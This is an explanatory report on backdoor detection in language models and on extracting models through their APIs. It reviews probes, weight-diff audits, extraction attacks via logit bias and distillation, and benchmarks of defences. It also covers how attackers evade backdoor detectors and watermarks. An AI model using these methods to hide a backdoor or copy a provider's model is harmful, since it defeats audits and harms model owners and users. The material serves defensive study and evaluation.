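The method is less promising when the trigger is a meaning rather than a specific string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 short texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. A score based on internal activity ranked that text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic. The text was an ordinary question about one of the books. It would not have triggered the backdoor, but it could have helped an auditor decide where to look.

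### Internal activity and clean copies

Some methods detect poisoning when the trigger appears instead of searching for the trigger beforehand. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports AUCs above 0.99 for probes on models that researchers had trained to turn hostile in response to a trigger, even when the probes' training examples did not contain that trigger.

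How well probes work can depend on how the attacker trained the backdoor. In tests on TrojAI's language models, probes averaged 0.998 when the planted response came immediately after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it came at a random point later in the text. Halloran and Bhatt cite other work in which detection depended heavily on the share of the data that was poisoned. Probes are also more useful for monitoring a model in use than for auditing it, because they have nothing to detect until someone sends the trigger.

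Detecting a trigger inside a model is also different from disabling it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of them did not control the switch. Turning off certain other features suppressed the switch.

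An auditor who has the original model can check what fine-tuning changed in a suspect model. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, an open model, and compared the results with the original. Their best method subtracts the original weights from the suspect's, finds the main directions of change and translates them into ranked lists of words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the hidden behaviour was in the top ten. An auditor would have to notice that word in the lists without knowing it in advance, as the researchers did.

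An attacker who knows the detection method can defeat it. Reordering the model's internal units, which does not change its behaviour, hid the backdoor from a comparison of weights. Comparing the two models' outputs or activity on ordinary text still revealed the backdoor, but training the backdoored model to match the original on such text defeated these comparisons. No single method resisted both tricks, so an auditor should compare the weights as well as the outputs or activity.

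Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained harmless control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as highly in these controls. The method shows which words a model has learned to detect, so the auditor still has to test whether a word causes harmful behavior. If the poison entered during pretraining, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments, the original model contains it too, so comparing it with the finished model may show nothing wrong.

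### Filtering the data or limiting the model

No detector described here can establish that a frontier model has no backdoors. Developers therefore have to rely partly on keeping poisoned data out of training and partly on limiting the harm a backdoored model can do.

The case for filtering is that poison kept out of training doesn't have to be detected or removed later. Filtering also protects everyone who uses the model, including people who download the weights and run them without safeguards. It is the main defence when the harm is in the text the model writes, such as slanted advice about a company, because restricting an assistant's tools would not stop it from giving that advice.

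Rewriting may not help much if it only partly works. It cut the average attack success rate to 30.7%, but an attacker who can try several prompts would probably still succeed. The weakened backdoor could also be harder to find. In the earlier example, lowering *a* from 0.9 to 0.3 raises the chance that 100,000 prompts all miss the backdoor from 91% to 97%, and TrojAI's best language-model detectors did worse on less reliable backdoors. Nobody appears to have tested whether rewriting has this effect in practice.

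Limits on what a deployed model can do work even if nobody knows the trigger. If an agent can connect only to approved addresses, it cannot download a script from an attacker's server, whatever prompted it to try. But the limits have to apply all the time. David C's rule of thumb is to reduce a model's privileges when it reads text from someone less trusted, but one trigger Hu and colleagues tested was a file path on the victim's own computer. An agent could encounter it while working for a trusted user on trusted files, with its full privileges.

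Strict limits also make agents less useful. A coding agent often needs to install software and run the code it writes. A subtle flaw in that code can still do damage later on a machine without those limits, so someone has to review the code as if an untrusted contractor had written it.

For agents, limits should come first because they cap the damage from backdoors, prompt injections and ordinary mistakes, whereas developers have to anticipate what poison looks like to filter it out. Limits help little with models that mainly give information or advice, so developers of those models have to depend more on the data. Most developers need both. In tests by Li and colleagues, defences designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another. Reese and colleagues also recommend combining defences, including careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin, filtering during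 use and continuous monitoring.

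## How can a model be copied by querying it, and how is the copy judged?

An attacker without access to a model's training data or weights can still attempt model extraction, which requires only queries. Researchers call the original model the *victim* and an imitation trained on its answers the *surrogate*. The number of queries the attacker can send is the *query budget*.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the aims an attacker might have. One is to recover the victim's parameters. Another is *fidelity*, meaning the surrogate gives the same answers as the victim, including the wrong ones. The easiest is *accuracy*, meaning the surrogate does the victim's task well. If a victim answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, a surrogate that answers all 100 correctly has 100% accuracy but 80% fidelity.

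An attacker who wants a cheap substitute for a paid service cares about accuracy, while one planning a second attack cares more about fidelity, because an adversarial input that fools a faithful copy will probably fool the original model too. The attacker can search for such an input on the copy, where the original model's owner cannot see the attempts.

Exact extraction is impossible for many networks because an engineer could double the weights leading into one unit and halve those leading out of it without changing any output. The most an attacker can hope for is a *functionally equivalent* network, which gives the same output for every input. In the worst case, even that takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with the network's width. (The NP-hardness result in the paper concerns checking whether two networks are equivalent when the weights of both are known.)

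*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) uses a definition of equivalence that tolerates small errors. Two models are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the outputs must be within 0.01 of each other on at least 99.9% of the inputs.

### Solving for the weights

Some simple models give themselves away completely in a few queries. Logistic regression, which many companies use for yes-or-no predictions, multiplies each input by a weight, adds an offset *b* and converts the total into a probability *p*. Reversing the conversion gives

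ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = **w** · **x** + *b*

where **x** is the list of inputs and **w** the list of weights. Each answer is therefore a linear equation in the unknown weights and offset. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, pointed out that a model with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 well-chosen queries are both necessary and sufficient. With two inputs, three queries are enough:

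| Input | Victim's answer, *p* | ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | *b* = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | *w*₁ = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.269 | −1 | *w*₂ = −1 |

The attacker can now calculate the model's answer to any other input without paying for a query. For the input (3, 1), the total is 3 − 1 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.881. The choice of queries matters, because (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) would reveal only the offset and the sum of the two weights.

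Tramèr and colleagues tested this on models they trained as stand-ins for real victims. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than $0.10 on Google's prediction service at the time. The cost does not depend on how much data the owner collected to train the model. On Amazon's service, they copied a classifier of handwritten digits in 70 seconds with 650 queries, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested.

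The same approach works on small neural networks, but the equations are no longer linear and the attacker has to solve them approximately. For a network with 2,225 unknown parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. When models returned only the predicted category, without probabilities, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries but still reached more than 99% agreement for several kinds of model.

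Extraction can also make it easier to recover information about the training data. An earlier attack on a face-recognition model would have needed about 800,000 queries to reconstruct recognisable faces of all 40 people in the training set. Tramèr and colleagues needed only 41,216 because they copied the model first and worked on the copy.

Jagielski and colleagues recovered larger networks by finding bends in their output. The networks had one hidden layer of units that output zero when their weighted input is negative and pass it through unchanged when it is positive. If an attacker moves the input along a straight line, the output follows straight segments that meet wherever a unit switches on or off. The change in slope at each bend reveals the relative sizes of that unit's weights. After about 600,000 queries, a copy of a 50,000-parameter network agreed with the original on all 10,000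 test images.

That is about 12 queries per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters would need 84 billion queries. Even with that many queries, the method would not work on a language model. It requires inputs that the attacker can vary smoothly and very precise outputs, whereas a language model reads separate tokens and has many more layers of different kinds.

### Recovering one layer of a language model

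An attacker can still recover a language model's last layer because of how the model chooses its next token. The earlier layers summarise the text so far as a list of numbers, the *hidden vector*. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights, **W**, to give every token in the vocabulary a score, or *logit*, which the model converts into a probability. The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of scores. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama, an open model, the vector has 4,096 numbers and the list has 32,000 scores.

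The hidden size therefore limits how the scores can vary. Suppose the hidden vector is a single number and **W** assigns three tokens the weights 2, −1 and 3. A hidden value of 1 gives the scores (2, −1, 3), and a hidden value of 2 gives (4, −2, 6). Every answer is a multiple of the first, so an outsider who collects several can infer that the hidden size is 1. For a hidden size of *h*, the outsider finds at most *h* independent answers, and every other answer is a weighted sum of those. The number of independent answers is the *rank* of the collection.

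In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this to attack commercial models. Rounding errors make every answer look slightly independent of the others, so they measured how much the answers varied in each direction and looked for a sharp drop. On open models, where they could check the result, the number of directions before the drop was usually within one of the true hidden size. The same calculation gives **W** multiplied by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix. Queries cannot remove all of that uncertainty, because the earlier layers could have used different coordinates for the hidden vector and produced the same scores. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes a refinement that narrows the unknown matrix to a rotation or reflection.

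No commercial API returned the scores of all tokens. OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a *logit bias*, a number that raises or lowers a chosen token's score. The attacker could add a large bias to four tokens so that they joined the normal top token in the top five. For each of the four, the attacker subtracted the top token's log probability and the bias from the token's own log probability, which gave its score relative to the top token's. The attacker then repeated this with the next four tokens.

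OpenAI gave permission for tests on five of its models and confirmed that the sizes found were correct:

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

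Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. For under $1,000, they measured GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden size at between 4,600 and 4,650. They estimated the true size at about 4,096, because hidden sizes are usually powers of two and faulty answers would inflate the measurement. OpenAI asked Carlini's team not to publish the true figure, so the estimate remains unconfirmed.

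The hidden size gives a rough idea of how large a model is, but the layer is a small part of the model. In the Llama model, **W** contains 131 million numbers, about 2% of the parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers and no immediate practical consequences of learning this one. Finlayson and colleagues saw a benefit for customers, who could use the pattern in the scores to detect that a provider had changed its model without telling them.

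### How providers changed their APIs

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response to the attack. A user reported in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that after 3 March a logit bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer changed the log probabilities the API returned.

This made the attack require more queries but did not prevent it. An attacker can raise a token's bias step by step until the model chooses that token, and the bias required reveals the token's score. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes this search as still possible with the options OpenAI offered. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, their most efficient method without log probabilities took 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 for their best method with them.

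Some providers have since removed log probabilities altogether. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, whether their absence was a bug. J_Kvt was told that the change was intended and that Gemini 3 models no longer return them.

Removing log probabilities from a model's output is not enough to protect it if customers can still set a bias on token scores. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recovered the complete last layer of a small model, up to the usual change of coordinates, by observing only which tokens it chose. They also exploited the rounding that occurs when a computer adds a bias to a score. This rounding can reveal the scores' absolute values, while earlier methods revealed only the differences between them. Under the paper's assumptions about the arithmetic,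 at most 52 queries recover a pair of scores exactly.

Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover a model's full scores from an API that doesn't let users set a logit bias. But removing that option would inconvenience customers who use it to block unwanted words or control the form of an answer.

### Training a surrogate on answers

An attacker can copy a model's abilities without any of its weights by using *distillation*, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. It is called extraction when someone uses it to copy a model without the owner's permission.

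To copy a language model, an attacker collects prompts, sends them to the model and saves the answers. The attacker then fine-tunes an existing model to predict each answer token by token, so a 500-token answer provides 500 tokens to train on. The text contains less information than the model's output probabilities would, because it doesn't show which other words were likely. However, a long answer can also show how to break a problem into steps.

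Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, measured how much the written reasoning in a model's answers helps a student trained on them. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on answers to 10,000 prompts scored 67.8% on a mathematics test. A second student, trained on the same answers with the reasoning removed, scored 31.4%. Some of that drop may have come from teaching the student to answer without working through the problem, rather than from withholding knowledge. The second student did no worse on programming problems, perhaps because a program already contains most of the reasoning.

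Training a copy on a model's answers rarely produces a perfect match. Jagielski and colleagues trained clothing-image classifiers on a victim model's answers, using the victim's own training images. Even when they also used the same random starting weights and order of training examples, the copies agreed with the victim on only 93.7% of test images and 65.7% of random inputs. Tiny differences in how graphics processors carry out calculations were enough to make the training runs diverge.

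Much of a surrogate's ability may also come from sources other than the victim. In another experiment, Jagielski and colleagues used about 130,000 public images to attack a classifier that its owner had trained on a billion private Instagram images. A surrogate trained on the public labels, without querying the victim, had the right category among its top five guesses 83.5% of the time. Training on the victim's outputs instead raised this to 84.8%, and raised top-five agreement with the victim from 85.0% to 86.4%. Without the comparison, 86.4% agreement might have looked like a successful theft, although querying the victim added only 1.4 percentage points.

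A query budget also omits some of the attacker's resources. On a standard set of small images, a surrogate trained with 250 queries and a large supply of unlabelled images reached 88.0% accuracy, while one trained with 4,000 queries and without that supply reached 86.5%. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) proposes specifying the number of different prompts separately from the number of queries, because an attacker with few good prompts can send each one several times and keep the best answer. The paper also recommends stating what the API accepts and returns, because an attack that needs log probabilities fails against a service that hides them.

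### Six attacks under the same conditions

Results from extraction studies are hard to compare because the studies have used different victims, prompts and budgets. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore built MEA-Bench, a benchmark they used to test six attacks under matched conditions. The victim was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the surrogate started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both open models. Each attack could send 1,000 queries and received only text in response.

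Four of the attacks used questions from a common pool, 80% of which were real users' requests to chatbots. Model Leeching put questions from the pool into its own templates. QEDKS started with three questions and generated nearly 1,000 more from templates and the victim's earlier answers.

Accuracy is the average score on six standard tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. To measure fidelity, Liu and colleagues gave the victim and each surrogate the same 3,000 prompts and compared their answers using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in wording and meaning. They rescaled the scores so that unrelated texts score about 0 and identical texts score 1. Repetition is the share of four-token sequences in an answer that repeat an earlier one.

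| Attack | How it trains the surrogate | Accuracy | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | To imitate the victim's full answers | 61.1% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | To imitate only the answer text extracted from each reply | 61.1% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| SODA | To prefer the victim's answers to the surrogate's own | 61.1% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| QEDKS | To imitate full answers to generated questions | 59.1% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
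| LoRD | By comparing its own candidate answers with the victim's | 57.4% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | To fool a second model that tries to tell its answers from the victim's | 55.8% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

SeqKD and Model Leeching had the same average accuracy but very different fidelity, probably because Model Leeching discards everything in the victim's reply except the short answer. A surrogate that answers "Canberra" where the victim writes a paragraph about Australia's capital is just as correct but uses very different words. Fidelity measured by BERTScore therefore differs from fidelity in Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, which was the share of inputs on which two classifiers chose the same category. Two long answers could reach opposite conclusions in similar words and still receive a fairly high BERTScore.

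The averages are equal, but scores on individual tests differ. Model Leeching scored 63.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 58.6% for SeqKD. On school mathematics problems, Model Leeching scored 77.5% and SeqKD 84.8%. The more elaborate training methods of LoRD and GAD did not improve the average.

Liu and colleagues also ran four of the attacks with 100 and 10,000 queries. More queries did not reliably help:

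| Attack | Accuracy with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries | Fidelity with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7%, 61.1%, 60.5% | 0.343, 0.337, 0.139 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7%, 61.1%, 56.3% | 0.337, 0.073, −0.009 |
| SODA | 60.9%, 61.1%, 61.4% | 0.344, 0.338, 0.159 |
| QEDKS | 59.9%, 59.1%, 57.7% | 0.350, 0.349, 0.350 |

With 10,000 queries, SeqKD's surrogate had also become very repetitive, and 46% of the four-token sequences in its answers were repeats. *ReAD* (2026), which studied how to divide a distillation budget between skills, found that larger budgets improved the targeted skill with diminishing returns and did more damage to other skills.

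### How much did the surrogates learn?

An accuracy of 61% does not show how much an attacker copied, because the surrogate was already a capable assistant before the attack. Liu and colleagues do not report its score before extraction, or the victim's score on the same tests. With both, a reader could calculate how much of the gap between the two models the attack had closed:

(score after − score before) / (victim's score − score before)

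Suppose the victim scores 80% and the surrogate scores 61% after training on the victim's answers. If the surrogate started at 40%, the attack closed just over half the gap. If it started at 60%, the attack closed only 5% of the gap. If it started at 63%, the training made it worse.

The results with 100 queries suggest that the surrogate scored close to 61% before training. SeqKD updated the surrogate's weights once for every 32 answers, so 100 answers allowed only three or four small updates. These probably taught the model little, yet it scored 60.7%, about the same as after 10,000 queries. The four attacks also had nearly identical fidelity with 100 queries, between 0.337 and 0.350, despite their different methods. The simplest explanation is that these figures mostly reflect the surrogate's performance before training. If so, most of the attacks in the benchmark added little to the average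 score or reduced it.

The benchmark does include one measurement from before extraction, for a different pair of models. On 508 multiple-choice questions, the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B chose the same answer as its victim, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, 27.8% of the time. After 1,000 queries, agreement was 25.2% for the surrogate trained with SeqKD and 46.7% for the one trained with QEDKS, so only QEDKS made the surrogate more like its victim on this measure. But high agreement does not prove that someone copied a model by querying it, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which came from the victim's developer and was not trained by the attackers, agreed with the victim 70.5% of the time.

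A useful test would also train a second surrogate on the same prompts but with answers from a different source, as Jagielski and colleagues did with public labels. Fine-tuning on any competent answers can improve a model's format and style, so only the first surrogate's advantage over the second would show what the victim's answers contributed.

### From 1,000 queries to millions

Developers have reported extraction campaigns with millions of queries. The benchmark may be a poor guide to what those campaigns achieve, partly because 1,000 general queries contain few examples of any particular skill. Judging by the make-up of the pool, about 20 of them would have been school mathematics problems from the set used in the tests. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, note that copying a model's general abilities usually takes much more data than copying one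 skill, and that reported campaigns concentrated on a few valuable skills, such as reasoning, coding and tool use. A million programming queries could greatly improve a copy's programming even if 10,000 mixed queries do not raise its average score on six tests.

The benchmark did not test tool use or long programming tasks. Five of its six accuracy tests were multiple-choice, and Liu and colleagues scored them by checking which option the surrogate assigned the highest probability, rather than by having it write an answer. A surrogate could get much better at writing software without scoring higher on such tests.

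The choice of models probably also left little to copy. Meta made both Llama models, and the smaller one could already do most of what the tests required. An attacker who queries a frontier model to improve a weaker one may start with a much larger gap between the two.

The attackers also did not adapt as a company would. Liu and colleagues kept most of each method's training settings fixed as the query budget grew, which made the comparison fair but may have contributed to the decline at 10,000 queries. A company whose surrogate began to repeat itself would probably notice, change the settings and discard bad answers. It could also combine the victim's answers with its own data and continue training the surrogate with reinforcement learning.

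Other differences make copying a commercial model harder. Liu and colleagues' victim model answered every query in full, and nobody was trying to close the attacker's account. Libon and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic return summaries of some models' reasoning instead of the original text. That text was part of what made the answers in Jiang's experiment useful for teaching mathematics. An attacker who sends millions of queries also has to pay for them and avoid detection long enough to collect the answers.

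## Do defences against copying work, in tests and in service?

A developer has four main defences against someone who copies its model by querying it. It can look for suspicious queries. It can alter the model's answers so that another model trained on them learns less. It can hide a statistical signal, called a *watermark*, in the answers and look for that signal in other companies' models. It can also test whether a suspect model behaves as if it were derived from its own. The last two defences do not prevent copying, but they could help to prove that it happened.

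Liu and colleagues tested ten defences of these kinds on MEA-Bench. The victim was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the surrogate started as a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model without post-training. Three of the benchmark's attacks sent 1,000 queries each. With no defence, the surrogate from QEDKS, an attack that generates its own questions, reached a fidelity of 0.142, on a scale where unrelated texts score about 0. SODA's surrogate reached only 0.043 and SeqKD's −0.019, so results against those two attacks are weak evidence that a defence works.

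### Detecting suspicious queries

A single query from a copying campaign can look perfectly ordinary, so detectors examine queries in groups. One detector in the benchmark uses *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). It turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares a group of new queries with past queries that the developer believes were innocent:

MMD² = (average similarity among new queries) + (average similarity among past queries) − 2 × (average similarity between new and past queries)

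If all three averages are 0.6, the result is 0 and the new queries look normal. If the average similarity between new and past queries drops to 0.5 and the other two averages stay the same, the result rises to 0.2. The developer sets the alarm threshold by comparing groups of innocent queries with one another, which requires no examples of attacks.

On MEA-Bench, MMD and another detector, SEAT, flagged every group of QEDKS queries. The templates and follow-up questions that QEDKS uses made its queries distinctive. MMD flagged none of the 20 groups of SeqKD queries, which were mostly real users' requests, and SEAT flagged one. A third detector, PRADA, also flagged one SeqKD group, but it flagged no QEDKS groups and wrongly flagged one of the four innocent groups. Four groups are too few to estimate a false positive rate. A detector that wrongly flags 30% of innocent groups would still have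 a 24% chance of flagging none of the four.

The same MMD method did much better in an earlier study, *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026), which tested it on 14 combinations of hostile and normal queries. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of groups of normal queries and caught every group that was entirely hostile. Among mixed groups, it caught 59.0% of those that were 5% hostile, 93.7% of those that were 10% hostile, and all of those that were at least 25% hostile.

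Group size probably explains part of the difference. Liu, Guo and Dong examined 1,500 queries at a time, while the benchmark used groups of 50. In a separate test with 5% hostile queries, detection fell from 74.4% to 1.2% when they cut the group from 1,500 queries to 100. The choice of normal queries matters too. Several of their comparisons set normal queries from one narrow task, such as film reviews, against hostile queries from Wikipedia text, so the two sets differed in subject as well as purpose. A general chatbot's customers ask about almost everything, so its traffic is probably closer to the harder case in MEA-Bench.

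An attacker can also choose queries that look more normal. When Liu, Guo and Dong tried this, detection of groups with 5% hostile queries fell from 84% to 70%, but the copy's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%. Contaminating the developer's record of innocent queries did more damage. When 5% of that record came from attackers, the detector wrongly flagged 62.7% of innocent groups. A developer could end up with such a record by failing to notice a slow campaign for months.

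Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if attackers are rare. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, and 100 of them belong to people copying its model. Its detector catches 99% of hostile accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. It will flag 99 hostile accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones, so only about 9% of its flags will be correct (99 ÷ 1,099).

Banning every flagged account would remove about ten innocent customers for each attacker. The service would do better to treat a flag as a reason to look for other evidence, such as a payment card that many flagged accounts share. The detector would be much more useful if attackers were common. With 20,000 hostile accounts among the million, it would flag 19,800 of them and 980 innocent ones, so 95% of its flags would be correct.

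### Answers that teach less

Three of the benchmark's defences alter the victim's answers. ADS steers the victim towards words that should increase a student's errors, DOGe retrains the victim's last layer to make its answers harder to learn from, and Trace Rewriting has a model rewrite each answer before the customer sees it. Liu and colleagues measured how accurate the surrogates were after training on the altered answers:

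| Attack | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |

ADS had the only sizeable effect. It cut the accuracy of the QEDKS surrogate by 3.5 percentage points and its fidelity from 0.142 to −0.074. With DOGe, the same surrogate was slightly more accurate and more faithful than with no defence. Most of the other changes were about a point or less, which could easily be chance variation between training runs.

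In DistillGuard, Jiang tested cruder alterations, including paraphrasing the answers, cutting them short, removing their reasoning, and replacing up to 30% of them with plausible wrong ones. Jiang tested nine versions, each on mathematics, programming and conversation. In 26 of the 27 results, the student model kept at least 93% of the score it reached without the defence.

Deliberately wrong answers harm customers more than they harm the student model. When 30% of the answers were wrong, the victim's mathematics score fell by nearly a quarter, while the student's fell only from 67.8% to 66.6%. The student's programming score rose slightly. An attacker could also check the answers and discard the wrong ones, though the attacker in this experiment did not try this.

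Only removing the reasoning had a large effect. It more than halved the student's mathematics score, but it also cut the victim's own score from 78.4% to 12.6%. Deleting a model's working after it has found an answer should not make the answer wrong, so the deletion probably removed or garbled many of the answers as well. If so, the student was learning from mostly useless mathematics answers, and the experiment exaggerates both how well hiding reasoning prevents copying and how much it harms the victim's own answers. A commercial provider can let its model reason in full, withhold the reasoning and still give the customer a correct answer.

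*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (LADS), by Diao and colleagues, changes only the randomness behind a model's answers, to avoid harming customers. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using randomness generated from a starting number called a seed. Normally every request gets a fresh seed, but LADS calculates the seed from the subject of the question and the number of times that account has asked about the subject.

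A customer with one account never gets the same seed twice, so the answers are as varied as usual. An attacker who spreads similar questions over 50 accounts collects many answers, but they are less varied because the third question on a subject has the same seed on every account. With the same seed, identical questions produce identical answers, and similar questions tend to produce similar ones.

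Diao and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the gap between the student's error on its training data and its error on new data. If an attacker sends *T* queries from each of *K* accounts, the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*KT*) with ordinary sampling, but only 1/√*T* with the simplest version of LADS, which ignores the subject of the query. With 50 accounts and 20,000 queries from each, an attacker facing this version collects a million answers but only 20,000 different ones, and the limit is about seven times as high as with ordinary sampling (√50 ≈ 7).

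In their experiments, a very large Qwen model answered ten versions of each question, and smaller models trained on the answers:

| Test | Student | Before training | After ordinary answers | After LADS answers | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 64% |
| School mathematics | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 74% |
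| Competition mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 61% |
| Competition mathematics | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 81% |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 56% |

This is better evidence than MEA-Bench provides, because the scores before training show that the students learned a lot and that LADS reduced their gains, though they kept more than half. Asking each question in ten ways also favoured the defence, since shared seeds matter most when the questions are nearly the same. An attacker who asked a wider range of questions would lose less of the gain.

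Diao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might get around LADS by sending all similar questions from one account, or by rewording them so that the system assigns them to different subjects. They did not test either method. LADS would also affect some innocent users, such as researchers who evaluate a model by sending the same questions from many accounts.

### Proving that a model is a copy

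To watermark text, a developer can use a secret key to put, say, a quarter of the model's vocabulary on a favoured list. The list changes with the preceding words, and the model chooses tokens on it slightly more often than it otherwise would. In 1,000 tokens of ordinary text, about 250 will be on the list by chance. If a suspect model's text contains 300, someone with the key can calculate that this would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 times. Developers hope that a student model trained on watermarked answers will pick up the preference for favoured tokens.

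Liu and colleagues tested three watermarks by training one surrogate on ordinary answers and another on watermarked ones. None of the three was a reliable way to tell the surrogates apart. The results for the Radioactivity method show why the comparison is necessary. The table gives p-values, the probability of a score at least as high if there were no watermark, so a low p-value is supposed to be evidence of copying.

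| Attack | Surrogate trained on ordinary answers | Surrogate trained on watermarked answers |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| SODA | 0.028 | 0.177 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |

For QEDKS, the detector found overwhelming evidence of a watermark in both surrogates, although one of them had not been trained on watermarked text. For SODA, a test at the conventional threshold of 0.05 would have flagged the surrogate trained on ordinary answers and missed the one trained on watermarked answers. A developer who tested only the suspect model could therefore confidently make a false accusation of copying.

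Diao and colleagues cite more successful work by Sander and colleagues, in which traces of a watermark survived in a student even when only a small part of its training data was watermarked. The benchmark's surrogates trained on just 1,000 answers, and SeqKD updated its surrogate's weights only about 30 times, so there was little opportunity to learn the watermark. A company that trains on millions of answers might end up with a much stronger trace of the watermark in its model.

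An attacker who suspects a watermark can rewrite the answers before training on them. Liu and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks of this kind on SeqKD surrogates. One paraphrased the answers with a model called DIPPER, and the other translated them into French and back. Both weakened the Radioactivity signal, raising its p-value from 0.309 to 0.528 or 0.797, but even the original value was no evidence of a watermark. For another watermark, GINSEW, paraphrasing raised the detector's score.

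Rewriting clearly harmed the copies. Translation reduced their accuracy by 5 to 11 percentage points, depending on the watermark. Paraphrasing reduced it by less than 4 points but more than halved their fidelity. These losses may be due more to the tools, both models from 2023, than to rewriting in general. When Jiang had a newer language model paraphrase the training answers as freely as it could while keeping them correct, the student scored 69.4% in mathematics, compared with 67.8% without paraphrasing.

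The tenth defence, DuFFin, needs no watermark. It gives the suspect and victim models the same multiple-choice questions and counts how often their answers match. Liu and colleagues compared three surrogates extracted from the victim with four models that had not been. The extracted model matched the victim more often in only two of the 12 pairings, so the test did worse than random guessing. A model from the victim's own developer had the highest match rate. Mistral-7B, made by a different company, matched the victim on 36.0% of the questions, compared with about 25% for each of the SeqKD and SODA surrogates, which had copied too little for a test to detect that they came from the victim.

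### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Providers have information that these experiments lack, including payment details, network addresses and the timing of requests. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

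That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer could easily reach. The limits on API access that ETSI suggests would therefore have little effect unless the provider could tell that the accounts belonged together. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. MMD is least effective at detecting this kind of diluted traffic.

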